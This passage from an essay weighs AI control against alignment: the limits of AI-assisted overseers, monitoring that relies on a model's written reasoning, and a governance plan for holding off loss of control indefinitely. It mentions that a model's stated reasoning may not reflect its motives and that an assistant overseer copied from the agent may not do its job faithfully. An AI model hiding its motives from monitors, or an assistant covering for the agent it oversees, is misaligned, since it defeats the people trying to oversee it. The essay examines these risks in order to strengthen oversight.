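In September, Kapoor and Narayanan added that alignment alone would not prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability, given the right investment and policy. This is more modest than the claim Alexander and his colleagues attacked. Kapoor and Narayanan still think extra money is better spent on control than on alignment, but this can be true even if control is not sufficient for every future system.

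The argument about AI-assisted overseers is weakest inside a developer, where the assistant may be another copy of the agent. People with such an assistant are stronger than the agent only if the assistant is aligned enough to do its job faithfully. An older model might be a safer assistant, but it falls further behind with each release. Monitoring has a similar weakness when it depends on models writing down what they intend. The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said a model's reasoning is not always an accurate picture of its motives. Alexander and his colleagues seem to be right that control that relies on AI needs some alignment to work.Tools that people operate themselves, such as a cable they can unplug or a halt system, don't need it, which is a good reason to build those first.

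*The Loss of Control Playbook* proposes using governance measures and technical controls to keep society in "perennial suspension", with loss of control possible but held off indefinitely. Even a small constant risk would defeat that plan. If the chance of an irrecoverable failure were 1% a year, the cumulative chance would pass 50% within 69 years. The yearly risk would have to keep falling, so the controls would have to improve faster than the models they restrain.
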